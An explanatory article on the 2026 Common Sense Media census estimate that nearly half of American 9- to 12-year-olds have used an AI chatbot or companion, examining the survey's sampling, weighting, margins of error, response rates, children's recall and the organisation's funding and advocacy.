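# How many 9- to 12-year-olds use AI chatbots: the 2026 Common Sense Media census

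## What was announced, by whom, and the terms it uses

On 27 October 2026 the American nonprofit Common Sense Media reported that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds in the United States had used an AI chatbot or AI companion. An AI chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. An AI companion is a chatbot for personal conversation, friendship or role-play. Supreet Mann, the organisation's director of research, presented the finding in *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), a short article on the website of the Youth AI Safety Institute, which Common Sense Media runs. The article summarises a longer report on young people's media habits, *The 2026 Common Sense Media Census* (2026), which Common Sense Media published the same day. Both use a survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17.

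Mann contrasted the figure with the official minimum age of 13 on the most popular chatbots. Reporters repeated the contrast, including in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), published on 30 October. The article and the report's own page both carry the October date, though some accounts place the announcement in November.

### The census series

The Common Sense Media census is a sample survey, not a census in the strict sense, which would count every member of a population. The researchers used answers from 1,211 young people to make estimates about the tens of millions of Americans in the same age range. "Nearly half" is therefore an estimate with sampling uncertainty.

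The series began in 2015, with further editions in 2019 and 2021. All three defined tweens as children aged 8 to 12 and teens as people aged 13 to 18, as in *Tweens, Teens, and Screens*, Common Sense Media's summary of the first edition. The 2019 survey had more than 1,600 respondents, according to THE Journal's *How Teens Consume Digital Media* (2019). The *Common Sense census* (2022), the report on the 2021 survey, states that the researchers drew separate samples in 2019 and 2021. The series therefore compares different groups of children over time rather than following the same children.

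For 2026, Common Sense Media changed its age groups, defining tweens as children aged 9 to 12 and teens as people aged 13 to 17. The change complicates comparisons with earlier years. In 2019, tweens averaged 4 hours 44 minutes a day of screen media outside school and homework, according to WARC, a marketing research publisher. The 2026 figure for a typical tween is about five hours, but some of the difference could come from leaving out 8-year-olds.

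The 2026 edition is also the first in the series to include questions about AI, so it shows the level of use in one year but not how fast use has grown.

### Who Common Sense Media is, and who pays for its work

Parents mostly know Common Sense Media for its age ratings of films, games and apps. The organisation also supplies teaching materials to schools, runs surveys, and campaigns for laws on children and technology. It is open about its campaigning, and described itself in a June 2026 press release with the words "We rate, educate, and advocate" (Common Sense Media, 2026). NPR called it an "online safety advocacy group".

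Common Sense Media does much of its campaigning in California, where an outside group can officially sponsor a bill it promotes. It sponsored Assembly Bill 1064, a 2025 proposal on AI companions and children, and won the support of more than two dozen organisations, as it announced in *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025). Lobbyists for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and for other technology companies opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Another bill the group sponsored, which requires warning labels on social media, became law the same month.

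On 9 January 2026, three months after the veto, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI, its former opponent, had merged their separate California ballot measures on children and AI. The joint measure would have required age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age, and banned advertising aimed at children. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* described the alliance as a surprise because the two had often been at odds. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported that other child-safety groups thought the protections too weak. By 12 February, OpenAI had abandoned the measure. In a joint statement with Encode AI, another advocacy group, Fairplay (2026) welcomed the decision and objected to an industry "writing its own rules" on the protection of children.

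Besides the political alliance, there is a financial tie through the Youth AI Safety Institute, which Common Sense Media (2026) launched on 5 May 2026 to set safety standards for the AI products that children use, test products against them and publish the results. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* that its budget is $20 million a year. The institute lists three "industry-related" funders: Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude; the OpenAI Foundation; and Pinterest. The other funders are foundations and wealthy individuals, including the Walton Family Foundation and the Bezos Family Foundation.

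The Institute acknowledges that some of its funders make products it tests, but says it has full editorial independence and is solely responsible for its research. Current employees and affiliates of funders may not sit on its board of advisers. Bruce Reed, head of AI at Common Sense Media, told Hendrix that the companies have no say in the tests or in what the Institute publishes. Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk", but it began publishing such assessments before the Institute existed, so they are better evidence of how the parent organisation behaves than of how the Institute will treat the companies that now partly fund it.

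Reed also said that the Institute would not do advocacy, while Common Sense Media would keep pushing for strong limits on AI companions. In practice, the two overlap. The October article appeared on the Institute's website, but its author is Common Sense Media's research director. In May, Reed hoped to get chatbot rules through the California legislature that year. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that Newsom signed a law in September limiting how long minors may talk to chatbots. OpenAI supported the law.

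Common Sense Media wants tighter rules, which gives it a reason to lead with the most striking number and present findings as grounds for action. When it published a survey of teens and AI companions in July 2025, it moved within a few sentences from the results to its support for a law banning such products for minors (Common Sense Media, 2025). The October article is milder but shows the same tendency. Mann led with the nearly half of tweens who had ever used a chatbot or companion, rather than the 26 percent who use AI at least weekly. She also wrote that age gating "doesn't appear to be working", which is as much a judgement about policy as a survey result.

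Yet the same article includes the 26 percent figure, the finding that few young users enjoy AI "a lot", and Mann's suggestion that children may treat it as a tool, much like a search engine. The advocacy affects emphasis and order, but nothing in the article suggests that it affected the numbers. A chatbot maker has little obvious interest in a headline about children under 13 using its product, so the industry funding, if it had any influence, would probably have worked against such a headline.

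Common Sense Media links the full report and the complete questionnaire from the October census page, so readers can check headlines against the wording of the survey questions. The organisation also published its questionnaire in 2021, as an appendix to *The Common Sense Census*.

### The other 2026 census

Common Sense Media published two surveys in 2026 with "census" in the title, and they are easy to confuse. The earlier one, *The Common Sense Media Census: AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026), came out on 8 June. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for it between 18 and 26 March. The census is the first in a planned yearly series on AI alone, separate from the series that began in 2015.

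| | June AI census | October census |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 8 June 2026 | 27 October 2026 |
| Respondents | 1,204, aged 9 to 17 | 1,211, aged 9 to 17 |
| Subject | AI of every kind, including for schoolwork | Free-time media, with AI as one kind among several |
| Headline figure for ages 9 to 17 | 86 percent use or interact with some form of AI | 65 percent have used AI in their free time |
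| Chatbot use among ages 9 to 12 | 58 percent | Nearly half (chatbot or companion) |

Before asking about AI in the June survey, the researchers showed children a definition of AI that included search-engine summaries, image generators and writing assistants such as Grammarly, as well as chatbots. A child who had only read the AI summary above Google results could truthfully say they used AI. That is how the survey could find that 81 percent of 9- to 12-year-olds used AI but only 58 percent used chatbots.

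The overall chatbot figure was 67 percent in June and 65 percent in October. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried* (2026), an article of 30 October, has the 67 percent figure in its headline and the 65 percent figure in the line below. The writer identified them as separate surveys, but a reader who skims could easily take them for one. A third survey, *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), adds to the confusion. The organisation published it in August, and it covers only teens, so it has no bearing on 9- to 12-year-olds.

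### How to read the figures

*Ever use* means having used something at least once, so a 10-year-old who typed one question into ChatGPT last year counts the same as a classmate who opens it every afternoon. The October headline figure, "nearly half," measures ever use. It also combines chatbots and companions, and one program can be either. A girl who asks ChatGPT to explain fractions is using it as a chatbot, but if she talks to it every evening as a friend, she is using it as a companion. The figure therefore doesn't show how many tweens have used AI as a companion.

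The *base* of a percentage is the group it is a share of. Mann reported that 15 percent of tween users enjoy AI "a lot". The base there is tweens who have used AI, about half of all tweens, so the finding amounts to roughly 7 percent of all tweens. Much of the disagreement between headlines about children and AI comes from their use of different bases.

The June AI census used a *probability panel*, a standing group of survey takers whom a polling firm has recruited by random selection. The firm, SSRS, recruits most of its panel by picking addresses at random from the US Postal Service's list. For this survey, it invited panel members who were parents to let a child answer. If a family had several children of the right age, the one with the most recent birthday took part. A poll that anyone can join through a website link may overrepresent families keen on AI, because its respondents select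 themselves.

Even a random sample includes too many people from some groups and too few from others. *Weighting* corrects for this by counting some answers as more than one person and others as less. In the June survey, children aged 9 to 11 made up 40.5 percent of those who answered but only about a third of Americans aged 9 to 17, so each of their answers had to count, on average, as about 0.8 of a person. Without weighting, the youngest children would have lowered the overall figure for AI use.

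The *margin of error* is the most that chance in sampling would shift an estimate in 95 of 100 samples. For the whole June sample it was 3.8 percentage points either way, so a result of 50 percent would mean a range of 46.2 to 53.8 percent. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, which rests on a similar panel survey of 1,458 teens, has a margin of 3.3 points. Margins are wider for subgroups because fewer people answered. They don't include errors from other sources, such as children misreading a question or hiding what they do from a parent in the room.

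Weighting has a cost in precision, and the *design effect* measures it: the factor by which weighting increases the variance of an estimate. With *n* respondents, each with a weight *w*, SSRS calculates it as

design effect = *n* × (sum of the squared weights) ÷ (sum of the weights)²

If everyone has the same weight, the design effect is exactly 1 and weighting doesn't reduce precision. With two respondents weighted 0.5 and 1.5, the squares of the weights add up to 2.5 and the weights to 2, so the design effect is 2 × 2.5 ÷ 2², or 1.25. For the June survey it was 1.77, so the 1,204 interviews gave about as much precision as 680 would have in an unweighted simple random sample. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, here about 1.33, so it was 3.8 points instead of the 2.8 that 1,204 equally weighted interviews would have given.

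## What the October 2026 census found about 9- to 12-year-olds

According to EconoTimes, Common Sense Media collected the answers for the October census between 29 April and 11 May 2026, late in the school year and almost six months before publication. About 49 percent of tweens had used AI in their free time, compared with 77 percent of teens and 65 percent of the whole sample. Far fewer used it every week. The table gives the main AI results with the base for each.

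| | Ages 9 to 12 | Ages 13 to 17 | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have ever used AI in free time | 49% | 77% | Everyone in the age group |
| Use AI at least weekly | 26% | 47% | Everyone in the age group |
| Time spent with AI on the day asked about | About an hour | About an hour | Those who used AI that day |
| Enjoy AI "a lot" | 15% | 11% | Those who have used AI |

The exact figure of 49 percent comes from EconoTimes. In her article for the Youth AI Safety Institute, Mann wrote only "almost half", but her other numbers bear it out. Each year of age has roughly the same number of children, so tweens make up about four ninths of Americans aged 9 to 17 and teens five ninths. If *t* is the percentage of tweens who have used AI, then

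(4/9 × *t*) + (5/9 × 77) = 65

and *t* comes to 50. The 65 and the 77 are themselves rounded, which allows anything from about 48 to 52, and "almost half" rules out the upper part of that range.

### What counted as use

The census describes use in two ways, "used AI in their free time" and "used an AI chatbot or companion", and the tween figure is 49 percent for both. EconoTimes treats them as separate measures. Mann's article may also reflect two measures. She wrote that 77 percent of teens had used AI in their free time, then in the next paragraph that "nearly three-quarters" of teens had used AI, which fits 73 or 74 percent better. That could just be loose wording. Common Sense Media describes the AI part of the survey as covering "generative AI tools such as chatbots and companions", so even two separate questions would have covered nearly the same activity. A child who had made pictures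 with an image generator but never chatted with a program might have answered them differently, but there were evidently too few such tweens to change the figure.

The words "free time" probably matter more. A 12-year-old who has used ChatGPT only for schoolwork could reasonably answer that she doesn't use AI in her free time, and the 49 percent would then not include her.

### Use by age

The share of children who had used a chatbot or companion rose from 36 percent at age 9 to 55 percent at 11 and 73 percent at 13, or about nine percentage points per year of age. Mann gave no figures for ages 10 and 12. If the rise is even, they would be about 45 and 64 percent, and the average for ages 9 to 12 would be about 50 percent, close to the reported 49. The single-age figures are rough, because a sample of 1,211 spread evenly across ages would include only about 135 children of each age.

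The share of children who have used AI rises little after age 13. If 73 percent of 13-year-olds have used it and the average for all teens is 77 percent, the average for ages 14 to 17 must be about 78 percent. Most of the increase between ages 9 and 17 has therefore appeared by 13, the official minimum age for the popular chatbots.

These figures compare children of different ages in the same spring, not the same children as they grow up, so today's 9-year-olds may use chatbots at different rates when they are older. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the 13-year-olds in the survey were 9 or 10 and the 9-year-olds were 5 or 6. The younger group has had chatbots around since about the start of school, and its rate at 13 could well be higher than 73 percent. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina who was not involved in the survey, told NPR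 that "just a few years ago, no one was using" the technology. Nearly all of the children who have ever used a chatbot first did so in the past three and a half years.

Smartphone ownership also rises with age. According to Common Sense Media, the share of children with their own smartphone nearly doubles between ages 9 and 10, passes half at 11 and is close to 100% at 17. The organisation suggests that the share may pass half at 11 because children are moving to middle school. Chatbot use also passes half at about 11, but the similar timing does not by itself show that children start using AI when they get a phone.

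Phone ownership can't fully explain AI use among the youngest children. If fewer than half of 10-year-olds own a phone, and ownership nearly doubles between ages 9 and 10, then not much more than a quarter of 9-year-olds own one. Yet 36 percent of 9-year-olds have used AI, so some must be using a tablet, a computer or someone else's phone. Parents who delay buying their child a phone are therefore not necessarily delaying the child's use of AI.

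Phone ownership was also fairly even across income levels, but computer access was not. Chatbots work on both phones and computers, so unequal computer access need not lead to unequal AI use. Mann published a breakdown of AI use by age only.

### From "almost half" to a given day

Nationally, 51% of tweens have never used AI in their free time. Another 26% use it at least once a week, and the remaining 23% use it less often, tried it and stopped, or have only just begun.

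Of the tweens who have tried AI, 53 percent (26 out of 49) are therefore weekly users, compared with 61 percent (47 out of 77) of the teens who have tried it. The two age groups differ more in whether they have tried AI than in whether they use it regularly once they have.

About three in four tweens don't use AI in a typical week, while nearly half of teens use it weekly. Mann's statement that AI "has quickly become a routine part of kids' lives" is therefore a fair description of many teens but fits tweens less well.

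Daily use is less certain. EconoTimes reported that 18 percent of the tweens who had tried a chatbot or companion used one "on the survey day". Since 49 of the 100 tweens had tried one, about 9 would have used one that day. Mann didn't include this figure in her article. If the 18 percent were a share of all tweens, the number would be 18. Both numbers are compatible with the weekly figure: the 26 weekly users would use AI on two or three days a week on average if there were 9 users a day, and on nearly five if there were 18. Nine is the better estimate because it uses the reported base, but it is provisional.

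The two accounts also disagree about which day the children described. Mann wrote that it was the day before the survey, and as the organisation's director of research she is the better authority. Asking about the previous day also makes more sense, because a child who answers in the afternoon can't yet know how much AI she will use that evening.

Tweens and teens who used AI on that day both spent about an hour with it, a figure EconoTimes gives as a median. Mann took this to suggest that once children start using AI, age makes little difference to how long they use it. That holds only for days when they use it. Teens are much more likely to be weekly users, so the average teen almost certainly spends more time with AI over a month than the average tween.

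The one-hour figure also gives extra weight to frequent users. A child who uses a chatbot every day is seven times as likely to have used one on the day in question as a child who uses one once a week. If daily users also have longer sessions, which seems likely, the typical tween who uses AI occasionally spends less than an hour on it at a time.

If 9 tweens in 100 spend an hour a day each, the total is 540 minutes, or between five and six minutes a day per tween across all 100. This figure is rough because the hour is a median, and a few very heavy users would raise the average. With 18 users instead of 9, the figure would double to about 11 minutes.

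### AI beside other media

A typical tween spends about five hours a day on screen entertainment, according to Common Sense Media. Five or six minutes would be about 2 percent of that, and 11 minutes less than 4 percent. Television and video, including short clips, take up the largest share of screen time for both tweens and teens. Watching short-form video, such as TikTok and YouTube Shorts, was the most common daily activity in the survey. Teens spend about eight hours a day on screen entertainment, and more than four in ten spend ten hours or more.

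There is no sign that AI has added to tweens' total screen time. Common Sense Media's *Two Years Into the Pandemic, Media Use Has Increased 17%* (2022), a summary of the previous edition, reported that entertainment screen use grew 17 percent between 2019 and 2021. Tweens averaged 4 hours 44 minutes in 2019. If their use grew at that rate, it reached about five and a half hours in 2021, compared with five hours in 2026. Dropping 8-year-olds from the age group should have raised the 2026 figure, if anything. The comparison is loose, because the time a "typical" tween spends may not be an average, and children spent more time at home in 2021 during the pandemic. Children could also have replaced some of their viewing with AI without changing the total.

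The researchers also asked which one platform young people couldn't live without. Mann reported that 66 percent of tweens and 32 percent of teens chose YouTube, while 4 percent of all respondents chose ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot in the survey. Combining the two age groups in the proportions used earlier puts YouTube at about 47 percent of all respondents. Even if no teen chose ChatGPT, at most 10 percent of tweens did.

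A question that allows only one answer misses products that children value but that aren't their favourite. A child who uses both ChatGPT and YouTube every day will probably name YouTube, and we couldn't tell from that answer how much the child would miss ChatGPT. About half of tweens had also never used AI in their free time, so they were unlikely to pick it.

### The gap between use and enjoyment

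Mann claims that the gap between use and enjoyment is wider for AI than for any other screen medium in the survey. Almost half of tweens have used AI, but only 15 percent of those users enjoy it "a lot". Among teen users the figure is 11 percent, though the difference could be due to chance.

Use is measured as a percentage of all tweens, but enjoyment as a percentage of only the tweens who use AI. Common Sense Media also mixes groups on the report's page, where it compares the share of all young people who use AI (65 percent) with separate enjoyment figures for tween and teen users. A reader might suspect that this mixing makes the gap look wider than it is.

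The published comparison makes the gap between using AI and enjoying it a lot look narrower than it is, because the two percentages have different bases. It subtracts 15 percent, the share of AI users who enjoy it a lot, from 49 percent, the share of all tweens who have used it, for a gap of 34 points. Only about 7 percent of all tweens (0.49 × 0.15) have used AI and enjoy it a lot, so the gap with a common base is 42 points. Correcting the bases can't shrink the gap for any medium, because the percentage who enjoy it a lot can't be higher among all tweens than among users alone.

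Counting every child who has ever used a chatbot inflates the gap between use and enjoyment, because it includes children who tried one once, found it dull and never went back. Counting only weekly users excludes those children. Even if all the tweens who enjoy AI a lot (7%) are also weekly users (26%), the gap is still 19 points.

| Comparison for ages 9 to 12 | Use | Enjoy "a lot" | Gap in points |
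|---|---|---|---|
| As published, with mixed bases | 49% | 15% | 34 |
| Ever use, all tweens as the base | 49% | 7% | 42 |
| Weekly use, all tweens as the base | 26% | At most 7% | At least 19 |

The choice between ever use and weekly use also affects how AI compares with other media. The two figures are almost the same for something most children watch every day, such as online video, but for AI among tweens, the weekly figure is just over half the ever-use figure. AI might still have the widest gap on a weekly measure, but its lead would be smaller. The size of a gap also depends on how many children use the medium. If only 10 percent use it, the gap can't exceed 10 points, even if all of them dislike it.

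The low level of enjoyment is more certain than the ranking. Even if every tween who enjoys AI a lot uses it weekly, they make up only 7 of every 26 weekly tween users, or fewer than three in ten. The rest don't necessarily dislike AI, since they include anyone who chose a milder answer than "a lot".

Mann offered two explanations. The first is that children use AI as they would a search engine or a word processor, and people don't generally love their tools. The second, which she applied only to teens, is that they have mixed feelings about their own AI use and so don't rate it as a good experience. Her main explanation for the younger group is therefore the first. It fits the small number who named ChatGPT as the platform they couldn't live without. It fits less well with the survey's focus on free time, when children need tools less than they do at school, although they might still use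 one to look up the rules of a game or settle an argument.

A third possible explanation for the low enjoyment figure, at least among tweens, is that many may have only tried AI briefly, since almost half of those who have used it don't use it weekly. If AI is simply a tool, frequent users should be lukewarm about it too. If the low figure comes mainly from children who tried it once or twice, enjoyment should be much higher among regular users, perhaps close to the 28 percent ceiling. Comparing enjoyment between weekly and occasional users would help distinguish these two explanations.

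Low enjoyment does not reliably predict that children will lose interest. Common Sense Media's first census, in 2015, found that young people used social media a great deal without enjoying it very much, and social media is still popular in 2026, including with children under 13. Mann worries that AI products will change. She wrote that companies increasingly design AI to be enjoyed, by giving it a personality or appealing to teens' social and emotional drives. The 15 percent figure describes the chatbots that tweens had tried by the spring of 2026, and more entertaining ones could produce a different result.

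## How precise and how trustworthy the 49 percent figure is

The 49 percent figure comes from the roughly 540 tweens among the 1,211 people in the October census. It may differ by chance from the true figure for all American 9- to 12-year-olds, and a formula can estimate the likely size of that error. Its accuracy also depends on which families took part and how well the children understood and answered the questions, but no formula can measure those effects.

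Common Sense Media describes the October sample as nationally representative, but its web page for the census doesn't name a polling firm or give a margin of error. Common Sense Media's June AI census, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), includes twelve pages on how the polling firm SSRS found the children and weighted their answers. The two surveys cover the same ages and almost the same number of children, and were done a few weeks apart, so the June methods are a good guide to October's. The methods may still differ, because Common Sense Media doesn't always use the same firm. For its survey on teens and schoolwork, Common Sense Media (2026) used NORC at the University of Chicago, which interviewed 1,017 teens between 30 April and 14 May, almost the same dates that EconoTimes gives for the October census.

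### From a list of addresses to a child's answers

SSRS first recruits a panel of adults by asking one adult at each randomly chosen address to join, and it finds some other members by dialling random prepaid mobile numbers.

For the June survey, SSRS selected panel members with a child aged 9 to 17 at home. It gave groups that were underrepresented in the panel a higher chance of selection, so the weighting had less to correct. It also set targets for survey language and the ages of children in the household.

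Parents received the invitation by email, and some also got it by text message. The parent confirmed having a child of the right age, gave consent, and handed the survey to the child with the most recent birthday. The child answered online, typically in about seven minutes, and could skip questions. Parent and child each received a payment. Fifty of the 1,204 children answered in Spanish and the rest in English, according to SSRS. The firm threw out ten completed surveys, eight because it couldn't confirm the child's age or gender and two because the child had rushed.

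SSRS then weighted the answers in two stages. The first made up for unequal chances of selection. A child with one eligible sibling was half as likely to be selected as an only child, so SSRS doubled that child's weight. It tripled the weight in families with three or more eligible children. It also gave more weight to online adults who resembled adults without internet access, since an online survey can't reach people who are offline.

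In the second stage, known as raking, SSRS adjusted the weights to match the sample to the population one trait at a time. The traits included the children's age and sex, race, region, and the parents' education, home ownership and internet use. Adjusting for one trait could slightly upset the match on another, so SSRS repeated the process until all of them matched at once. Most of the targets came from the Census Bureau's 2024 American Community Survey, and the rest from SSRS's own weighted panel. Finally, SSRS trimmed the most extreme weights so that no single child would count too much.

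The weighting had to correct several imbalances in the June sample. About 73 percent of the participating parents were women, compared with about 55 percent of all parents with children this age. Only 3.7 percent had not finished high school, compared with about a tenth of all these parents. Before weighting, 66 percent were online "almost constantly", compared with about 53 percent after.

The last imbalance probably matters most for a survey about AI. In an invented example, if 55 percent of tweens with constantly connected parents and 42 percent of other tweens had used a chatbot, the raw sample would give about 51 percent and the weighted sample about 49, so weighting would have removed an error of nearly two points.

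### How large the margins are

The margin of error for a percentage is

margin = 1.96 × √(deff × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the reported share, *n* is the number of children who answered, and deff is the design effect. The 1.96 sets the margin at the usual 95 percent level.

If the October sample was spread evenly over the nine years of age, it included about 540 tweens. With June's design effect of 1.77, the margin for the headline figure is

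1.96 × √(1.77 × 0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 540) = 0.056

or 5.6 percentage points either way. The true share of tweens who have used AI in their free time could therefore be anywhere from about 43 to 55 percent, before any errors other than chance.

| October result | Children (assumed) | Margin in points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweens who have ever used AI: 49% | 540 | ±5.6 | 43 to 55% |
| Tweens who use AI weekly: 26% | 540 | ±4.9 | 21 to 31% |
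| 9-year-olds who have used AI: 36% | 135 | ±10.8 | 25 to 47% |
| 11-year-olds who have used AI: 55% | 135 | ±11.2 | 44 to 66% |
| 13-year-olds who have used AI: 73% | 135 | ±10.0 | 63 to 83% |
| Tween users who enjoy AI "a lot": 15% | 265 | ±5.7 | 9 to 21% |

The assumptions behind the table make little difference to the main result. About 600 tweens answered the June survey, which over-represented the youngest children. With 600 tweens in October, the margin would be 5.3 points instead of 5.6. Changing the design effect instead would give a margin of 4.8 points at 1.3 and 6.7 points at 2.5. A design effect of 1.77 is not unusual for this kind of survey. Pew Research Center's 3.3-point margin for its 1,458 teens implies a design effect of about 1.65, and Pew used a different firm and panel.

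"Almost half" fairly describes a result with this margin. The survey can't show whether the true share is just under or just over half, and a repeat with a new sample could easily produce a figure above half. The researchers would need to survey almost 1,900 tweens to reduce the margin to three points.

Mann's other headline figure, "more than a third of 9-year-olds", is much less precise, and the true share could be anywhere from a quarter to nearly half. The increase with age is more certain. The margin of error for a difference between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which is about 15 points for ages 9 and 13. The reported difference is 37 points, too large for chance to explain, but the average increase per year of age could be between about 6 and 13 points. Tween and teen users differ by 4 points in how many enjoy AI "a lot", but the margin for that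 difference is almost 7 points, so it may not be real.

The least reliable number is the median of one hour that tweens spent with AI on the day the survey asked about. If 18 percent of tween users had used AI that day, the median is based on fewer than 50 children's answers. Mann's suggestion that age makes little difference to how long children use AI depends on this median.

### Families who did not take part

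SSRS reports two response rates for June, 85 percent and 4 percent. The 85 percent is the share of invited children who completed the survey, 1,204 out of 1,421, after a parent had already opened the invitation and agreed. The 4 percent also includes the earlier stages, starting with the adults SSRS first approached about joining the panel, most of whom never joined.

Many parents also dropped out between those stages. SSRS screened out 285 parents who had no child of the right age or did not consent, which it says was 6 percent of those it invited. It must therefore have invited about 4,750, of whom about 3,000 apparently dropped out before being screened out or passing the survey on. The published 4 percent seems to have been calculated with the 85 percent rate as the last step. If so, counting the missing parents would lower it to just over 1 percent.

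A low response rate does not by itself make a result wrong. The error depends on how different the missing families are:

error = (1 − response rate) × (share among those who answered − share among those who didn't)

Even at a response rate of 4 percent, nonresponse would cause no error if 49 percent of the tweens who didn't answer had also used AI. If only 44 percent of them had, the survey's figure would be almost 5 points too high. Weighting reduces this error when the missing families differ from those who answered in education or internet use, but it can't correct for differences in how parents with the same education and habits feel about children and screens.

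Any bias from who took part most likely makes the 49 percent figure too high. SSRS invited only panel members who take surveys online, and parents who keep a 9-year-old away from devices have more reason than most to ignore a request to have the child use one. Nonresponse could also lower the figure, because parents who are too busy to answer emails may also be too busy to supervise their children online. The October census asked about television, games and social media as well as AI, so parents had less reason to refuse because of AI in particular.

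### A parent in the room

Because the link goes to the parent, many children probably answer on the parent's phone or computer, with the parent close by. A 10-year-old who has used ChatGPT against a family rule has a good reason to deny it. Such denials would make the 49 percent figure too low.

The June survey offers some evidence that children keep their experiences with AI from adults. Of the chatbot users aged 9 to 17 who had seen something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age, 53 percent had not told a trusted adult, and another 14 percent declined to say whether they had. Children who don't tell their parents about a bad experience with a chatbot may also not want to admit, with their parents present, that they use one.

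Parents can also help by reading out a question or explaining a word. *Translation, cultural adaptation and validation of a patient‐reported experience measure for children* tested a Swedish questionnaire about health care and found no obvious difference between interviews where children read the questions themselves and those where a parent or carer read them aloud. But those children had little to hide about a clinic visit. A researcher was also there to turn back to the child whenever the adult began to answer, which nobody does in an online survey at home.

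### What children can remember

No one has compared what the children in either census said about AI with records of what they did. The closest evidence is about smartphones, where an app can log how long a child uses the phone.

*Passive Sensing of Preteens' Smartphone Use* used an app to log phone use by preteens in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, a large American research project, and compared the logs with estimates from the children and their parents. The children's estimates had a correlation of 0.49 with the logs, so they accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in real use. Fifty-three children reported less use than the app recorded, and 14 reported more. The parents' estimates had no significant correlation with the logs, whether made before the logging period (0.22) or after it (−0.06). Asking tweens about their own screen time is therefore imperfect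 but probably better than asking their parents.

Recent memories are more accurate. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, the same app recorded an average of 1.64 hours of social media use on the phones of 495 adolescents. The adolescents' own estimates averaged 1.63 hours when researchers asked just after the logging period, but only 1.44 hours when the question covered the past year. Those with larger vocabularies were less likely to under-report, so younger children, who know fewer words, might under-report more.

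An average can be accurate even when most individual answers are wrong, because children's high and low guesses can cancel out. *Screen time and physical activity in children and adolescents aged 10–15 years* found no significant difference between app and questionnaire results for the group as a whole, but large differences for individuals. In a meta-analysis cited in *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students*, fewer than 10 percent of estimates were within 5 percent of the logged time.

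These studies mainly apply to the hour that tweens reported spending with AI on the day before the survey. They had to remember only one day back, so the average should be close to the truth. The small number of children is a bigger source of error in that figure than faulty memory.

The 49 percent figure depends much less on memory, because a child only has to know whether she has ever used a chatbot. The most likely mistake is forgetting that she briefly tried one a year ago, which would make the figure slightly too low.

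Weekly use falls somewhere between the two, since a child has to recall how often she uses AI and then choose the answer that fits. In interviews for *Cognitive interviewing methodology in the development of a pediatric item bank*, a project on health questionnaires, children as young as 8 understood a range of answer choices and could report accurately on the past seven days. But in interviews for *Testing ActiveYou II*, some children aged 10 to 14 could remember how often they took part in an activity but could not match it to the categories on offer. That study was small and covered children with disabilities, so its results may not apply to tweens in general. Still, they are a reason to treat the 26 percent for weekly use with more caution than its sampling margin suggests. It is not obvious whether this kind of error would make the figure too high or too low.

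### Whether a 9-year-old knows what a chatbot is

A 9-year-old may find it harder than an adult to tell ChatGPT from the AI summary above a list of Google results, or from a voice assistant such as Alexa. The 49 percent figure is too high if children count Alexa as a chatbot, and too low if they chat with an AI character inside a game or a social media app without realising that it is AI.

Researchers can try to prevent such confusion by telling children what to leave out. In an earlier survey on AI companions, respondents read that the questions were not about homework helpers, image generators or voice assistants, according to a presentation by Michael Robb of Common Sense Media. But a clear definition works only if the child reads it and keeps it in mind. *Seven core qualities of good vs. bad play?* lists what any survey requires of a child: reading, self-control and some ability to think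 abstractly about their own life.

Some children in the June survey were confused. The researchers asked everyone who said they used or interacted with AI which tool they used most. About 3 percent of the whole sample then answered that they didn't use any, and another 3 percent were unsure or named nothing specific. The researchers also grouped Google's Gemini chatbot and its search summaries in one category, so the results can't show how many children who said "Google" meant a chatbot.

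Most tweens do seem to have made some distinction between chatbots and other AI, though. In the June survey, 81 percent said they used AI of some kind, but only 58 percent said they had used a chatbot. The two figures would have been about equal if tweens had treated all AI as the same thing. Some may still have been confused, and if one in five of those who had used only other kinds of AI wrongly said they had used a chatbot, the 58 percent figure would be about 6 points too high.

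### How much wrong answers could matter

Mistakes in opposite directions largely cancel out when the true share is close to half. Suppose that 10 percent of tweens who have used AI say they haven't, and 10 percent of those who haven't say they have. If *t* is the true share, the survey would find

0.9 × *t* + 0.1 × (1 − *t*)

and for that to equal 49 percent, *t* must be 48.75 percent, which is almost the same.

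Careless answers distort the results more at ages where use is far below or above 50 percent. At the same error rate, the reported 36 percent of 9-year-olds would correspond to a true 32.5 percent, and the reported 73 percent of 13-year-olds to about 79 percent. Because these errors make different ages look more alike than they are, use may rise more steeply with age than the published figures show.

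One-sided mistakes are more serious. If 10 percent of the tweens who have used AI deny it and nobody makes the opposite mistake, the true share is about 54 percent. If instead 10 percent of those who have never used it say they have, the true share is about 43 percent. Either mistake would shift the result by about as much as the sampling margin. Nobody has measured how common such mistakes are in this survey, but with both these mistakes and chance considered, a true share anywhere from 40 to 60 percent is plausible. A share of 20 or 80 percent would be plausible only if a very large number of children answered wrongly in the same direction.

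The survey's date adds another error, which is likely to grow. Jacqueline Nesi, a Brown University psychologist who advised on the June AI census, wrote in *New data*, a post in her newsletter technosapiens, that gathering data on children and AI is like chasing a napkin in the wind. If more tweens have tried AI since the spring, when the October census collected its answers, the 49 percent figure is now too low.

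### Reasons to trust the figure

Inviting families at random is a strength of the survey, even with so many refusals, because families can't sign up out of enthusiasm or worry about AI. A family on the SSRS panel had to be picked at random twice, first by address and then from the panel, and parents joined the panel before being asked about children and AI. The people who answer may still be unusual, but their feelings about AI are less likely to be the reason.

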